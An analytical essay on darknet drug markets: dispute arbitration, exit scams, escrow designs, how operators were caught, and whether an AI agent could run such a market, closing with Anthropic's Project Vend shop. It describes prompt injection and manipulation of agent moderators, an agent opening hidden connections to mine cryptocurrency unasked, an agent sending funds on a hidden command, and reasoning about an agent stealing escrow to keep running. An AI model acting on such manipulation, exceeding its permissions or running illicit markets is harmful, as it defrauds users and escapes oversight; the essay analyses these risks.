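If an order is worth $100 and losing the dispute costs the buyer $20, mainly the trouble of setting up a new account, lying pays once p, the chance that the lie succeeds, is above 20 / 120, or about 17%. An arbitrator who catches four liars out of five leaves p at 20%, so a false claim still earns $4 on average (0.2 × $100 − 0.8 × $20). For an order of $1,100, roughly the size at which escrow began to help sales on AlphaBay, the threshold falls to 1.8%.

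The obvious remedy is to penalize people who lose disputes, for example by taking a deposit from anyone who opens one and keeping it if they lose. If the arbitrator believes half of all liars, the penalty on a $100 order has to be at least $100 to deter them. But honest buyers would face the same penalty. If an honest buyer has a chance q of being believed, complaining about an order worth v is worthwhile only when q·v > (1 − q)·c, where c is the penalty. With a $100 penalty on a $100 order, an honest buyer who expects to lose more often than not would do better to accept the loss. So a penalty works well only if the arbitrator believes honest people much more often than liars. If it has only two conflicting stories to go on, it may believe both groups about equally often.

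Compromise has a similar problem. If an arbitrator orders a half refund whenever the evidence is unclear and never penalizes false claims, a buyer who lies about a $100 order gets $50 back each time.

Vendors usually have more to lose. Andrei and colleagues mention a $300 deposit on AlphaBay, which a vendor could forfeit by cheating. A deposit that deters a vendor from cheating one customer does little to stop him from cheating everyone at once and leaving. If the deposit is all he can lose, failing to send a single $100 order pays only if his chance of getting away with it is above 75%. If he takes 30 such orders, sends none of them and one decision settles them all, he stands to gain $3,000 while risking the same $300, and the threshold drops to about 9%.

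This calculation assumes that people have no conscience and don't think ahead, which is untrue of most. A regular buyer who wants to keep using a trusted vendor loses much more than $20 by lying, and a buyer who complains repeatedly from one account becomes less credible each time. These deterrents help explain why most orders on Silk Road seem to have gone well. The main problem is cheats who are willing to abandon their accounts, and their number depends on how easy the arbitrator is to fool.

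### The same weakness in every copy

Suppose a market has five human moderators, and a certain false story always fools one of them and never the others. If the market assigns cases at random, a cheat who tells that story has a 20% chance of success and makes an average of $4 per attempt on the figures above. If copies of one AI model that falls for the story replace all five moderators, the cheat succeeds nearly every time and makes close to $100 per attempt.

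An agent that settles disputes might wrongly accept a certain kind of sympathetic complaint or forged receipt, or treat text in the evidence as an instruction from the operator. Customers have already talked AI shopkeepers into discounts. Once one cheat finds such a flaw, others can exploit it too, and losses can grow as fast as word spreads.

On a market like Empire, where the average order was about $108, a human moderator who decided 20 disputes in a day and got them all wrong would send about $2,200 to the wrong people. If buyers found a trick that always fooled an agent moderator and used it on 10% of the market's roughly 4,300 daily orders, vendors would lose about $46,000 a day. The market would earn about $23,000 a day at Incognito's 5% commission, so the operator couldn't afford to compensate vendors for long. The 10% is an assumption, but even at half that rate, compensating vendors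 would take the entire commission.

Human moderators were not very reliable either. One buyer in Cheung's sample accused moderators of deleting complaints about a vendor who sold a useless fraud guide, and a vendor accused a market's owner of banning vendors to steal their money. These accusations came from angry people, and other users defended the staff. Still, a moderator who controls refunds is an obvious person to bribe. An agent has no use for a bribe, but its owner could take one and tell the agent to favour whoever paid.

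Human moderators who follow the same guidelines might also all accept the same fake tracking page. When the owner discovers a flaw shared by every copy of the agent, they can correct all the copies at once. The owner could also have a different model check the rulings, which would help as long as the two models did not make the same mistakes.

The flaw is hard to discover. A seller on a lawful site might appeal with a delivery record, but on an anonymous market only the buyer knows what arrived, so a ruling for a liar can look exactly like a ruling for an honest buyer. The owner would probably have to detect the problem indirectly, from a jump in disputes or a run of losses by vendors with good records. A cheat who made only a few claims a week might never show up in those figures.

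An agent could probably settle disputes over small orders about as well as the moderators did, at least until someone found a reliable trick, and the market could absorb the occasional bad ruling. Large orders are riskier because a cheat needs to win only rarely to make money. An owner could leave those disputes to a person, just as Cazes made the final decisions on AlphaBay's. An agent with no person behind it would have to cap the size of orders held in escrow, which would turn away the buyers who want escrow most.

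## Would buyers and vendors trust an agent with their money?

An agent that judged every dispute fairly could still steal the money held in escrow. To protect buyers from dishonest vendors, the operator has to be able to send that money to either side of a dispute, and on most markets an operator who can do that can send it anywhere, including to itself.

Users mostly accept the operator holding their money in escrow, because the alternative is to pay an unknown vendor in advance. On the forum described in *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service*, experienced buyers publicly scold vendors who avoid escrow. The operator is also a stranger, but one who would lose the commissions on all future sales by running off with the money. So the arrangement is safe only while those commissions are worth more to the operator than the money in escrow.

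### How Evolution, Agora and Incognito closed

Evolution attracted users after Silk Road's fall by promising less fraud through central escrow, according to Motherboard. In March 2015 its vendors noticed that withdrawals had slowed. The two administrators, known as Verto and Kimble, blamed a rush of large requests and promised to fix the problem within 24 hours, KrebsOnSecurity (2015) reported. The market and its forum went offline before then. A Reddit user who claimed access to the site's internal systems announced that the pair had taken everything.

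They took more than $12 million by some vendors' estimates, but Farrell warned at the time, in *Why ‘Dark Web’ drug markets will keep on imploding*, that bitcoin's wild price swings made any dollar figure doubtful.

Agora, by then the largest market, closed five months later. Its administrators said that new research had exposed a weakness in Tor that could reveal their servers' locations, and that they had seen suspicious activity around the servers (BBC's *Dark web marketplace shuts down over security concerns*). They asked customers to stop sending bitcoin (Computing's *Tor weakness fears cause Agora dark market to temporarily close*, 2015). They also advised vendors to cancel unsent orders and promised to sort out problems with withdrawals, but gave no guarantee for orders in dispute (IBTimes' *Agora dark web marketplace goes offline to strengthen defences*). Buyers and sellers then got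 their money back, according to *Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs*.

Agora's administrators could have stolen their customers' money, as Evolution's did, and nobody outside knows why they didn't. They may have been honest with their customers. They may also have hoped to reopen the market, though they never did. They described the closure as temporary and promised to keep every account and its history, and customers they had robbed would have been unlikely to come back.

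Incognito's closure in March 2024 began like Evolution's. Users couldn't withdraw their money, and the administrators blamed recent changes to the withdrawal system. A few days later, they used the home page to demand payments ranging from $100 for the smallest vendors to $20,000 for the largest (KrebsOnSecurity, 2024). They threatened to publish 557,000 orders and 862,000 transaction codes, and a public list showed which vendors had paid. Incognito had offered to encrypt users' messages for them and delete the messages after a set time. The administrators now told users that they had deleted nothing and that a surprising number of people had relied on the site's encryption.

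Police arrested Rui-Siang Lin that May, according to The Record's *Taiwanese national sentenced to 30 years for running darknet Incognito Market*. He was sentenced to 30 years and must forfeit about $105 million, which matches the value of all the drugs sold on the site. His own profit was a little over $6 million.

Users can't reliably tell in advance whether a darknet market's operator will steal their money. Brett Johnson, a former criminal who built an early cybercrime forum called Shadowcrew, told KrebsOnSecurity that all darknet markets are exit scams unless the police shut them down first, though Agora is a counterexample.

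### What ratings can't show about an operator

Social scientists study darknet markets because large numbers of strangers trade there with no court to help them. Most of this research is about trust in vendors, and it suggests that ratings partly substitute for courts. Przepiorka, Norbutas and Corten (2017) concluded in *Order without Law* that order can emerge even among traders "with doubtful intentions". Sellers with better ratings charged more and sold faster, according to a summary by NSCR, a Dutch crime research institute.

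On Agora, established vendors with high ratings charged about 20% more than those with low ratings. New vendors' ratings made no difference to their prices, presumably because a handful of reviews tells buyers little. *Reputation Dynamics* also fitted a mathematical model to Agora's cannabis sellers. It estimated that a new vendor whose rating fell from 5.0 to 4.99 could expect to lose about 2% of all future profits if their cannabis was good, and about 11% if it was bad. The model implies that without ratings, sellers would have left as soon as they could and the market would have collapsed.

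Evolution's disappearance was a natural experiment because vendors who moved to another market lost their ratings. *Dealing with Uncertainty* (2021), an economic study of those vendors, found that their prices fell by up to 9% on average and recovered after about three months. It estimates that a good reputation is worth about $1,650 a week to a vendor.

The effect of reputation on prices varies. *The Risk Creates the Reward* (Holtkamp, Duxbury and Haynie, 2025) examined 10,465 drug exchanges on the market Silk Road 3.1 and found that ratings affected prices more for drugs such as heroin than for prescription drugs, perhaps because buyers can check a branded pill's packaging and markings in a photo. The paper also cites a review of earlier research in which about 41% of studies found that a good reputation had no effect on prices or lowered them.

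None of this gives users much protection against an operator. A vendor makes many small sales, so a buyer who gets cheated can warn the next one, but an operator's exit scam happens once, and the money is gone before anyone can write a review. Users also can't tell from two years of prompt payments whether an operator is planning to leave with their money.

Still, exit scams don't seem to deter people for long. One reader who commented on KrebsOnSecurity's 2015 report had lost about $300 to Evolution and had already registered with several other markets. That is one anonymous person, but vendors' prices recovered quickly, which suggests that many other buyers also kept buying. So an agent might not need to earn much trust to get its first customers, since buyers have repeatedly given money to anonymous humans with no better credentials.

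### When stealing pays better than staying

A simple model shows what keeps a selfish operator honest. Let F be the fees the operator collects each month and E the money in escrow. Let r be the monthly discount rate, or how much less the operator values money that arrives a month later, and h the risk each month that the market closes for good, for example because police seize it.

Call the value of staying honest V. A month from now, the operator will have collected F and, with probability 1 − h, will still have a market worth V. Discounting both by one month gives

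V = (F + (1 − h)·V) / (1 + r), which simplifies to V = F / (r + h).

Staying pays as long as F / (r + h) > E.

Suppose a market earns $0.4 million a month in fees and holds $3 million in escrow, and the operator's discount rate is 1% a month. If the risk of closure is 5% a month, staying is worth $0.4 million / 0.06, or about $6.7 million, so the operator does better to leave the escrow alone. If the risk is 15%, staying is worth only $2.5 million, less than the operator would get by stealing the escrow. Theft becomes more profitable when the risk exceeds about 12.3% a month, at which point the operator can expect the market to last about eight more months.

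The temptation to steal depends on the commission and how long money stays in escrow. Growth alone doesn't increase it, because fees and escrow both rise with sales. At Incognito's 5% commission, $0.4 million in monthly fees implies $8 million in monthly sales, so $3 million in escrow is about 11 days of sales. If buyers confirmed their orders twice as fast, escrow would fall to $1.5 million, and theft would not pay until the risk of closure reached nearly 26% a month.

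An operator can also raise E just before leaving by blocking withdrawals while deposits continue. In the example, one week of this would add as much as $1.9 million. An operator who planned this would find theft worthwhile at a closure risk of about 7%, instead of 12%. Evolution and Incognito both blocked or delayed withdrawals before the theft became public, so a sudden delay is one of the few warnings users get, though it usually comes too late to help them.

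Anything the police do to make a market's closure more likely also gives its operators a reason to steal. Vital City's *A Narcotics Everything Store* similarly argues that markets would have an incentive to regulate themselves if they did not face a constant threat of closure.

Incognito's figures allow a rough check. Its 5% commission on $105 million of sales comes to $5.25 million, or about $128,000 a month over 41 months. Lin took at least $1 million, which is about eight months of average commissions. At a 1% monthly discount rate, stealing it made sense if he thought the risk of closure was above about 12% a month. That would have been a reasonable fear, since police arrested him two months later. But Incognito's fees had probably grown by 2024, which would raise the threshold. Lin could also charge vendors to keep their records private. If half of the roughly 1,800 vendors had paid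 him an average of $1,000, he would have made another $0.9 million.

The model leaves out running costs, holds fees, escrow and risk constant, and treats arrest as nothing worse than a loss of income. It also assumes that an operator who steals the money gets away with it, but Lin did not. And it can't explain Agora's orderly closure, because in the model an operator who has decided to leave for good always gains by taking the escrow. To explain that closure, it would need to include the operator's hope of reopening, fear of revenge or conscience.

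### Would an agent be any more honest?

An agent may have more reason than a human operator to stay in business instead of stealing its users' money, because it can't go to prison. Suppose a human operator would pay $5 million to avoid arrest. At a closure risk of 5% a month, that adds an expected cost of $0.25 million a month, which cuts the value of staying from $6.7 million to $2.5 million. This operator would steal the $3 million if disappearing ended the danger. An agent with no owner wouldn't face that cost, so staying would still be worth $6.7 million to it, more than it could steal. If it were also harder to shut down than a human-run market, staying would be worth even more.

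The risk of closure affects the value of staying far more than the discount rate does. Even to an agent with a discount rate of zero, which values next year's money as highly as today's, staying would be worth only $2.7 million at a closure risk of 15%.

Even an agent with no desire for wealth could have a motive to steal, because it would need money to keep running if it paid for its own computing power. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, point out that money is useful for almost any goal, so an agent may pursue it as a means to another goal. They cite an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that opened hidden network connections and began mining cryptocurrency without being told to. An agent that expected the police to seize its server might take the escrow to pay for a new one.

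If the agent has an owner, the agent's attitude to money may hardly matter. The owner can change its instructions, replace the model or, with a copy of the keys that control the escrow, move the money directly. The honesty condition then applies to the owner, and the fees, escrow and fear of prison are the same as before.

Software may have one advantage over a person. A person can't prove that they won't change their mind, but a programmer can write a payment system that sends money only to the buyer or the vendor, and publish the code. However, it is hard to prove that the market actually runs that code. A site that advertises an incorruptible AI could have a human typing the replies, and users couldn't tell.

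Marino and Juels describe projects that try to solve this problem with trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. Such a processor can issue a signed record of the code it has loaded. In principle it could also create the escrow keys inside the sealed area, so that no person ever held them. Users would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and know who could update the software, since an owner with that power could later add a way to take the money. Blocking all updates would prevent this, but it would also prevent repairs.

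Repairs would matter because even an honest agent can lose its users' money. AIxbt, an agent that held its own cryptocurrency, sent about $100,000 to an attacker who had secretly given it a command. Another agent, Lobstar Wilde, sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of the intended $100 tip. Neither agent ran a marketplace, and developers can reduce the kind of weakness that caused both losses. But cryptocurrency payments are generally irreversible, so a market's users would bear the cost of any remaining errors. The signed record would not help them foresee those errors, since it identifies the code without showing how well it works.

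Many users probably wouldn't check the record anyway. Incognito's customers could have encrypted their own messages, but many let the site do it. Replacing the staff with copies of an agent would remove another safeguard, because a human colleague can warn users, as the Reddit user with apparent inside access did at Evolution. The copies would be unlikely to do that if the owner controlled them all.

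### Escrow that the operator can't take

Users would need to trust the agent less if it never controlled the money, as in shared-key (multisignature) escrow. The buyer pays into an account with three keys, held by the buyer, the vendor and the operator, and any two keys can move the money. The buyer and vendor release the payment together when an order goes well, but if they disagree, the operator sides with one of them. An operator who disappears can't take the payment, although a disputed order may stay stuck.

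Shared-key escrow spread after thieves emptied the escrow of Silk Road 2.0, Silk Road's successor. *Hard Interventions and Innovation in Crypto-Drug Markets* (Horton-Eddison and Di Cristofaro, 2017) compared discussions on the two sites and found that the theft made users more determined to adopt better escrow. By 2017, four of the five most popular markets offered a shared-key option, according to *Updating Escrow* (Global Drug Policy Observatory, 2017).

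Customers may not use shared keys even when a market offers them. Evolution offered them, but apparently too few customers chose them to prevent the theft. A commenter on KrebsOnSecurity who signed as Nicholas Weaver said that shared keys made bitcoin, already awkward, harder to use and also weakened privacy. The public ledger linked the buyer's payment directly to the vendor instead of mixing it with everyone else's in the market's accounts. If police identified one side, they could use the ledger to find the other.

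Even partial use of shared-key accounts would help, though. If they held half of the $3 million in the earlier example, the operator could steal only $1.5 million, and staying would be the better choice even at a closure risk of 15%.

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that can hold cryptocurrency and pay it out by fixed rules that even its creator usually can't change. It can refund the buyer if the vendor never accepts the order, pay the vendor when the buyer confirms delivery, or split the money in a proportion both have approved.

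| Type of escrow | Who can move the money | If the operator disappears | Who decides whether the parcel arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | The operator alone | Users lose whatever the operator held | The operator, if buyer and vendor disagree |
| Shared-key | Any two of the buyer, vendor and operator | Buyer and vendor can settle together, but a disputed payment is stuck | The operator, if buyer and vendor disagree |
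| Smart contract | The program, under its fixed rules | The program keeps running | Nobody, unless the contract relies on a mediator or an outside source of data |

Neither shared keys nor smart contracts can detect whether a parcel arrived. Without a deadline, a buyer who has received the goods can leave the vendor unpaid by doing nothing, and *The Security Reference Architecture for Blockchains* (2019), a survey of security weaknesses, reports that many buyers did this. The programmer can add a deadline after which the vendor is paid automatically, but then a vendor who has sent nothing can collect the money if the buyer doesn't object in time.

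A contract can get outside information, such as a courier's delivery record, through a service called an oracle. But a delivery record doesn't show what was in the box, and users have to trust whoever runs the oracle. This makes mailed drugs close to the worst case for automatic payment. Some digital goods suit it better, because a program can test certain stolen data, such as an encryption key, without an oracle.

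In 2016, Ari Juels, Ahmed Kosba and Elaine Shi studied "criminal smart contracts", programs that would pay for a crime automatically once they could verify that someone had committed it. As Marino and Juels summarise that work, criminals who would never trust one another could do business because the contract guarantees payment. Marino and Juels fear that AI agents will use such contracts to recruit human accomplices and suppliers, some of whom may not know they are working for an AI. They call this harm "automaticity". The other two harms they name are "autonomy", meaning that outsiders can't easily halt or reverse what the agent does, and "anonymity", meaning that investigators may be unable to tell which agent was responsible or whether it was an agent at all.

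This position paper relies on a few incidents rather than an experiment, and it acknowledges its weak points. Exchanges can identify customers, stablecoin issuers can freeze balances, and some contracts can be shut off. A critic might also say that these are familiar cryptocurrency crimes with a new perpetrator. To reduce the risk, the paper proposes testing agents before release for a tendency to create fraudulent contracts or trade on the dark web, limiting what agents can spend, and requiring a human signature on their payments. These measures could restrain a lawful company's agent, but the owner of a criminal market would have no reason to adopt the spending limits or the signature requirement.

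In a drug market, an agent would probably be most trustworthy if it held only the third key and used it to rule on disputes. The worst it could then do to the escrow would be to side with the wrong party or conspire with one of them. *The Security Reference Architecture for Blockchains* suggests further protections, such as making the mediator post a bond or requiring a majority of several mediators. A majority would add little if the mediators were copies of one model, because they would all have the same weaknesses. Shared keys also protect only the money. An agent that handled the orders could still keep a record of who bought what, as Incognito did, and its owner could threaten to publish it.

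## How have operators been caught, and would an agent avoid their mistakes?

A market's records can expose its operator as well as its users. When federal agents arrested Ross Ulbricht, they found on his laptop a journal about running Silk Road, thousands of pages of chats with his staff, and spreadsheets of the site's servers, expenses and profits. *United States of America v. Ulbricht* (Lynch, 2017), the appeals court ruling that upheld his conviction, lists these records.

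Operational security means keeping outsiders from linking an operator's identity, servers and money. Investigators have made those links through operators' earlier online activity, payments, servers, informants, undercover officers and records seized from other markets. Most cases combined several of these.

| Market | Convicted or suspected operator | Arrest | Evidence the authorities have made public |
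|---|---|---|---|
| Silk Road | Ross Ulbricht | October 2013 | Old forum posts, a leaking server, an undercover officer among the staff, bitcoin records |
| Hansa | Two German men | June 2017 | An exposed server, chat logs containing their names, a payment to a hosting company |
| AlphaBay | Alexandre Cazes | July 2017 | A personal email address and reused usernames |
| Empire Market | Raheim Hamilton and Thomas Pavey | By June 2024 | Earlier sales of counterfeit money on AlphaBay |
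| Archetyp | A 30-year-old German | June 2025 | Intelligence that several countries shared and cross-checked |
| Dream Market | Owe Martin Andresen | May 2026 | Transfers of old commissions, and gold sent to his home |

These are only the operators whom the police caught, or believe they caught. Even if all of them had reused an old username, that wouldn't prove that reusing a name gets operators caught, because the uncaught ones may have done it just as often. Investigators also choose what to disclose. The Dutch police, for example, told WIRED that they were withholding some details of the Hansa case to protect their methods and sources. Clues that look decisive afterwards may not have looked so at the time. Before the New York investigators identified Ulbricht, a team in Maryland had pursued two other men.

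None of these operators was an AI agent, so any judgment about how an agent would do is an inference from the human cases.

### Traces of an earlier life

In 2011 someone called "Altoid" promoted Silk Road on a bitcoin forum. Later that year Altoid advertised there for an "IT pro" to help run the site and gave a Gmail address, which led investigators to Ulbricht, according to the criminal complaint reported by KrebsOnSecurity (2013). AlphaBay's welcome email to new forum members in December 2014 also had Cazes's personal email address in its header, and investigators learned of it two years later, according to the forfeiture complaint quoted by VICE. Lawfare noted that he had also used the name "Alpha02" on other sites.

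Both men made these mistakes while their markets were new. An agent has no old usernames or personal email account, and it could advertise a new market under a new name. But somebody has to start the agent, and an owner who gives it access to their own accounts or files also gives it personal details to leak. Software automatically inserted Cazes's email address into each welcome email, and an agent could repeat an owner's mistake in the same way.

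An agent has no vanity either, but its owner could be as vain as past operators. Ulbricht wrote in his journal that "Silk Road is going to become a phenomenon", and Cazes owned a Lamborghini and a Porsche.

The clearest gain for an owner who uses an AI agent is that they would spend less time running the market themselves. In September 2013, the FBI recorded when Ulbricht's home connection was active and compared this with the times when Dread Pirate Roberts, as Silk Road's operator called himself, was logged in. *Declaration of Christopher Tarbell* (Tarbell, 2014), a sworn statement by the FBI agent who led the case, describes this comparison. If an innocent suspect were online half the time, ten of the operator's log-ins would all fall within the suspect's online hours by chance about once in 1,000 times, but two would do so one time in four. An owner who leaves the daily work to an AI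 agent creates fewer such matches.

### Payments

Dream Market's main administrator, known as "Speedstepper", stayed unidentified for years after the market closed in 2019. Courts convicted three other administrators, but none of those cases publicly identified him. Wallets holding millions of dollars in commissions sat almost untouched.

Then, in November and December 2022, someone moved the money. According to DEA's *German Citizen Charged with Laundering Funds Linked to Prominent Darknet Marketplace* (2026), only a person with the market's original private keys could have done that. Prosecutors allege that it was Owe Martin Andresen, and that in August 2023 he used some of the money to buy gold bars through a cryptocurrency company in Atlanta and had them sent to his home in Germany. German police arrested him in May 2026 and found about $1.7 million in gold. Andresen faces money laundering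 charges in Germany and the United States, and no court has yet ruled on his guilt.

If the allegations are true, Speedstepper's case also illustrates the selection problem, because until late 2022 he was one of the operators whom court files don't describe.

Bitcoin's public ledger also helped confirm Ulbricht's role. Agents seized about $18 million in bitcoin from his laptop and traced 89% of it to Silk Road's servers.

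An agent without an owner could spend its profits on its own running costs, and would never need to convert them into gold or anything else a person can enjoy. An owner who wants the profits still has to collect them, which exposes the owner whether a person or an agent ran the market. Running an agent also requires payments for computing power and perhaps for access to a model, and each payment creates another record that might lead back to whoever set up the account.

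### Servers

In early June 2013, Tarbell and a colleague noticed that some of the data from Silk Road's login page came from an internet address outside Tor. The page's software was badly configured and revealed the server's real address, which belonged to a data centre in Iceland. Icelandic police secretly copied the server on 23 July. Its code contained the address of a backup server, and the backup's code contained the address of another.

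This is the FBI's account of its own work, but Ulbricht's log describes leaked addresses in March 2013 and on two days in May. He moved to new servers to deal with them. The two leaks on May 26 followed changes he had made to the discussion forum.

An agent might do better than a human operator because it can check its own settings after every change and doesn't get tired. But it might also change the software far more often, giving it more chances to make a mistake. In an invented example, a human makes 40 changes a year, each with a 1% chance of exposing the server, and an agent makes 200, each with a 0.5% chance. The human has about a 33% chance of at least one exposure that year (1 − 0.99⁴⁰), and the agent about 63% (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰), even though each of its changes is half as risky. An agent that tested its work well could have a much lower error rate. But if several markets used copies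 of the same agent, an investigator who found a flaw in one would know what to look for in the others.

A seized server would probably also reveal more if an agent had run the market. Ulbricht chose to keep a journal, whereas an agent usually needs written instructions and a record of what it has done. Those files could show what the owner ordered and when. If the agent used a commercial model, the model's provider would have received much of the same text and might have noticed what the agent was doing. An open-weight model avoids that, but it has to run on a computer that somebody owns or rents, and companies that rent out computers keep customer records.

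### Informants and undercover officers

Investigators of Silk Road looked for junior staff, persuaded them to cooperate and took over their accounts. Jared Der-Yeghiayan, a federal agent, used one of these accounts, a support staff member's account called "Cirrus", to chat with Dread Pirate Roberts and get into the staff's private chat system.

On 1 October 2013, agents watched Ulbricht enter a public library in San Francisco. A few minutes later, Dread Pirate Roberts appeared in the staff chat. Der-Yeghiayan, as Cirrus, asked him to look at some messages that users had flagged, which would require him to log in to the market. When he did, Der-Yeghiayan signalled to another agent, who arrested Ulbricht while his laptop was open. An FBI computer scientist quoted by Lawfare thought the laptop's encryption would have made it useless as evidence if Ulbricht had managed to close it.

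Thai police likewise caught Cazes while he was logged in. He was restarting AlphaBay after an outage that the authorities had caused.

If an agent replaced the whole staff, police would lose this method, though Dream Market's case suggests that convicting the staff doesn't always expose the person at the top. Undercover purchases would still be useful. Officers bought drugs and false driving licences on AlphaBay for more than a year, which helped them locate vendors.

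Police could also try to deceive the agent. Ulbricht paid $50,000 for inside information that supposedly came from a corrupt government employee. The employee did not exist, and the seller was Carl Force, who was working undercover for the US Drug Enforcement Administration. Force allegedly kept the money, and he later went to prison for crimes connected with the investigation. Ulbricht was not always fooled, though. When an anonymous user demanded $250,000 to keep Ulbricht's identity secret, but named the wrong man, he dismissed the threat as "bogus".

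An operator's agent would read messages from thousands of strangers, any of whom could pretend to be the owner, a vendor in trouble or a hosting company. If it could be talked into revealing something about its servers, an investigator could keep trying until one approach worked. An agent that kept no memory between conversations would be especially vulnerable, because it wouldn't recognise repeated attempts. Restricting what the agent knows and can do would limit the damage, but an agent that makes all of an operator's decisions needs broad access.

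Whoever takes control of an AI agent working as a moderator also gets the powers of its account. Shaun Bridges, a corrupt Secret Service agent on the Silk Road case, allegedly used a captured staff account to reset users' passwords and steal $350,000 in bitcoin.

The trick police used on Ulbricht and Cazes could also work on an agent's owner. If the agent asks its owner for help with problems it can't solve, police could cause such a problem to gain some influence over when the owner logs in. An agent that needs help less often would give police fewer chances to do this.

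### Records from other markets

According to the US Department of Justice, Pavey and Hamilton sold counterfeit money together on AlphaBay. Authorities seized AlphaBay's servers about seven months before the two men opened Empire. Ligon (2024) reported in *Two Men Charged With Running Darknet Marketplace Empire Market* that prosecutors first charged them over the counterfeit money and added the Empire charges later.

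When the U.S. Department of Justice announced Hamilton's sentence in October 2026, it did not explain how investigators had identified the pair. AlphaBay's records may have led investigators to them, but this is a guess. They were caught even though Empire had vanished in the summer of 2020, when its operators took an estimated $30 million in bitcoin from users, according to The Record.

The public account of the Archetyp case is too general to identify a single cause. Eurojust, the European Union's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, says that Europol, the EU's police agency, exchanged intelligence, ran "extensive cross-checks" and helped identify the most important suspects. Cross-checking presumably means comparing names, addresses and accounts in different countries' files. If so, every market that police seize makes the next investigation a little easier by adding to those files.

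An agent wouldn't appear in those files under an old vendor name. It could also learn how a market works from published studies and court papers, whereas Hamilton had learned partly by selling on one. Its writing would be less distinctive than a person's, since the same model writes for many lawful users. But people who start criminal markets have often bought or sold on another, and an agent can't erase its owner's old orders from a database the police already hold. A seized copy of the agent would also give investigators a new kind of record, since they could compare its code and instructions with those of other markets and perhaps link several to one owner.

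### How the Dutch police took over Hansa

The Hansa investigation used nearly all of these methods. It began in 2016 with a tip from a security company, which had found that Hansa's administrators were testing new features on a server in a Dutch data centre. The live market was behind Tor, but the test server was visible on the ordinary internet.

Dutch police monitored the machine's traffic and found that it was connected to the live market's server and to two more in Germany. They copied all of them. One of the German servers held years of chats between the two administrators, including both men's full names and one man's home address. German police were already investigating the pair over a website that sold pirated ebooks. The Dutch thought they could take over the drug market without alarming its users if the Germans arrested the men for piracy.

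Then activity on the servers stopped. The police suspect that their copying had alerted the administrators, who moved the market elsewhere. In April 2017 the police found it again by tracing bitcoin that the administrators had sent from an address in the old chats. The bitcoin had gone to a payment company with an office in the Netherlands, and that company had to disclose the final recipient, a hosting firm in Lithuania.

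On 20 June, German police raided both men's homes and seized their computers while the drives were unencrypted. The men gave up their passwords under questioning, including those for the system they used to talk to their moderators. Meanwhile, Dutch officers in Lithuania copied the market's database to their own servers as it changed, so the site never really went offline, the team's leader told KrebsOnSecurity. The police had Dutch judicial authorisation for the takeover, according to International Business Times UK.

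They then changed Hansa's code to collect evidence:

- The site began recording users' passwords.
- It kept a copy of each message before encrypting it, which revealed many buyers' home addresses.
- It saved the location data in vendors' photos before removing it. The police faked a fault that deleted every photo, so vendors had to upload them again, and more than 50 dealers revealed their locations.
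- It offered vendors a doctored backup file that reported their internet addresses when opened, and 64 vendors opened it.
- It stopped using shared-key escrow, which allowed the police to seize 1,200 bitcoin.

By the end, the police had some data on 420,000 users, including at least 10,000 home addresses. Most of this account comes from the officers, and WIRED could not independently confirm parts of it.

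### Could users tell that police had taken over an agent?

During those weeks, Hansa users' photos disappeared, and the police closed registration for ten days because they couldn't keep up with reporting about 1,000 transactions a day to Europol. Users seem to have found innocent explanations for these changes. Some defended the closure on social media as a way to teach AlphaBay's former customers Hansa's rules.

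AlphaBay's users couldn't tell what had happened to their market either. The FBI wanted its closure to look like an exit scam so that users would move to another market without suspecting the police.

An agent operator would probably be easier to impersonate than Hansa's administrators, whose old conversations the Dutch officers had to study first. Police who seized an agent's server might get the agent itself, with its instructions and its memory of past disputes. They could change a few instructions and leave it running, and it would go on answering users in the same style. If the agent relied on a commercial model, they would also need the owner's account, the provider's help or a different model. Users might notice that a different model changed the replies, but they would see the same change if the owner had upgraded the model.

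A valid digital signature wouldn't prove who wrote a post, because it shows only that the writer has the private key. Dread Pirate Roberts signed his posts so that users could check they were his, and the government found the key he used on Ulbricht's laptop.

Signed records of the code being run, which some processors can issue, would be better evidence because altered code would produce a different record. The few users who checked these records might notice if the police had changed the agent. But the Dutch police got most of their evidence from the website, where people typed their passwords and uploaded their photos. If the record covered only the agent and its escrow keys, the police could alter the website without changing the record.

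The agent could watch continuously for intrusions and might notice one, as Hansa's administrators apparently did when the police first copied their servers. But once the police controlled its server, they would also control much of what it could observe and any warning it tried to send through the site. Hansa's moderators missed the takeover even though they had their own computers.

An owner who was still free would be the person most likely to raise an alarm. They could notice that the profits had stopped or that the agent no longer obeyed, and warn users somewhere else. The Dutch plan avoided this problem because the Germans arrested both administrators on the day of the takeover. With an agent, police might find the server long before they found the owner, and a secret takeover could last only until the owner next checked. If the agent had no owner, police would have nobody to arrest,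 but there would also be nobody outside the server to notice that police controlled it.

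## How well do AI agents run lawful businesses today?

Since 2025, researchers have had AI agents run lawful businesses, both simulated and real. These experiments are the best evidence of how an agent would handle the commercial side of a marketplace operator's job, though the agents ran shops and online services, not marketplaces for other sellers.

### A shop in Anthropic's office

In early 2025, Anthropic let its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. *Project Vend* explains that the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on the office chat system. Staff from Anthropic's partner in the experiment, the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, restocked the fridge and, without telling Claudius, acted as its wholesaler.

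The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, Claudius bought many metal cubes and sold them below cost, which caused the shop's steepest loss.

Anthropic employees also talked Claudius into giving discounts and free items. One pointed out that a 25% employee discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were employees. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but resumed offering them within days.

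Anthropic then switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and gave Claudius better tools, including software to track customers and a record of what each item had cost. By Anthropic's second report, *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius rarely had a week with a loss. One of the most effective changes was a simple requirement to look up prices and delivery times before making an offer, which raised Claudius's prices and made its promises more realistic.

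Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. Discounts then fell by about 80%, but the chief executive agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks they shared many blind spots.

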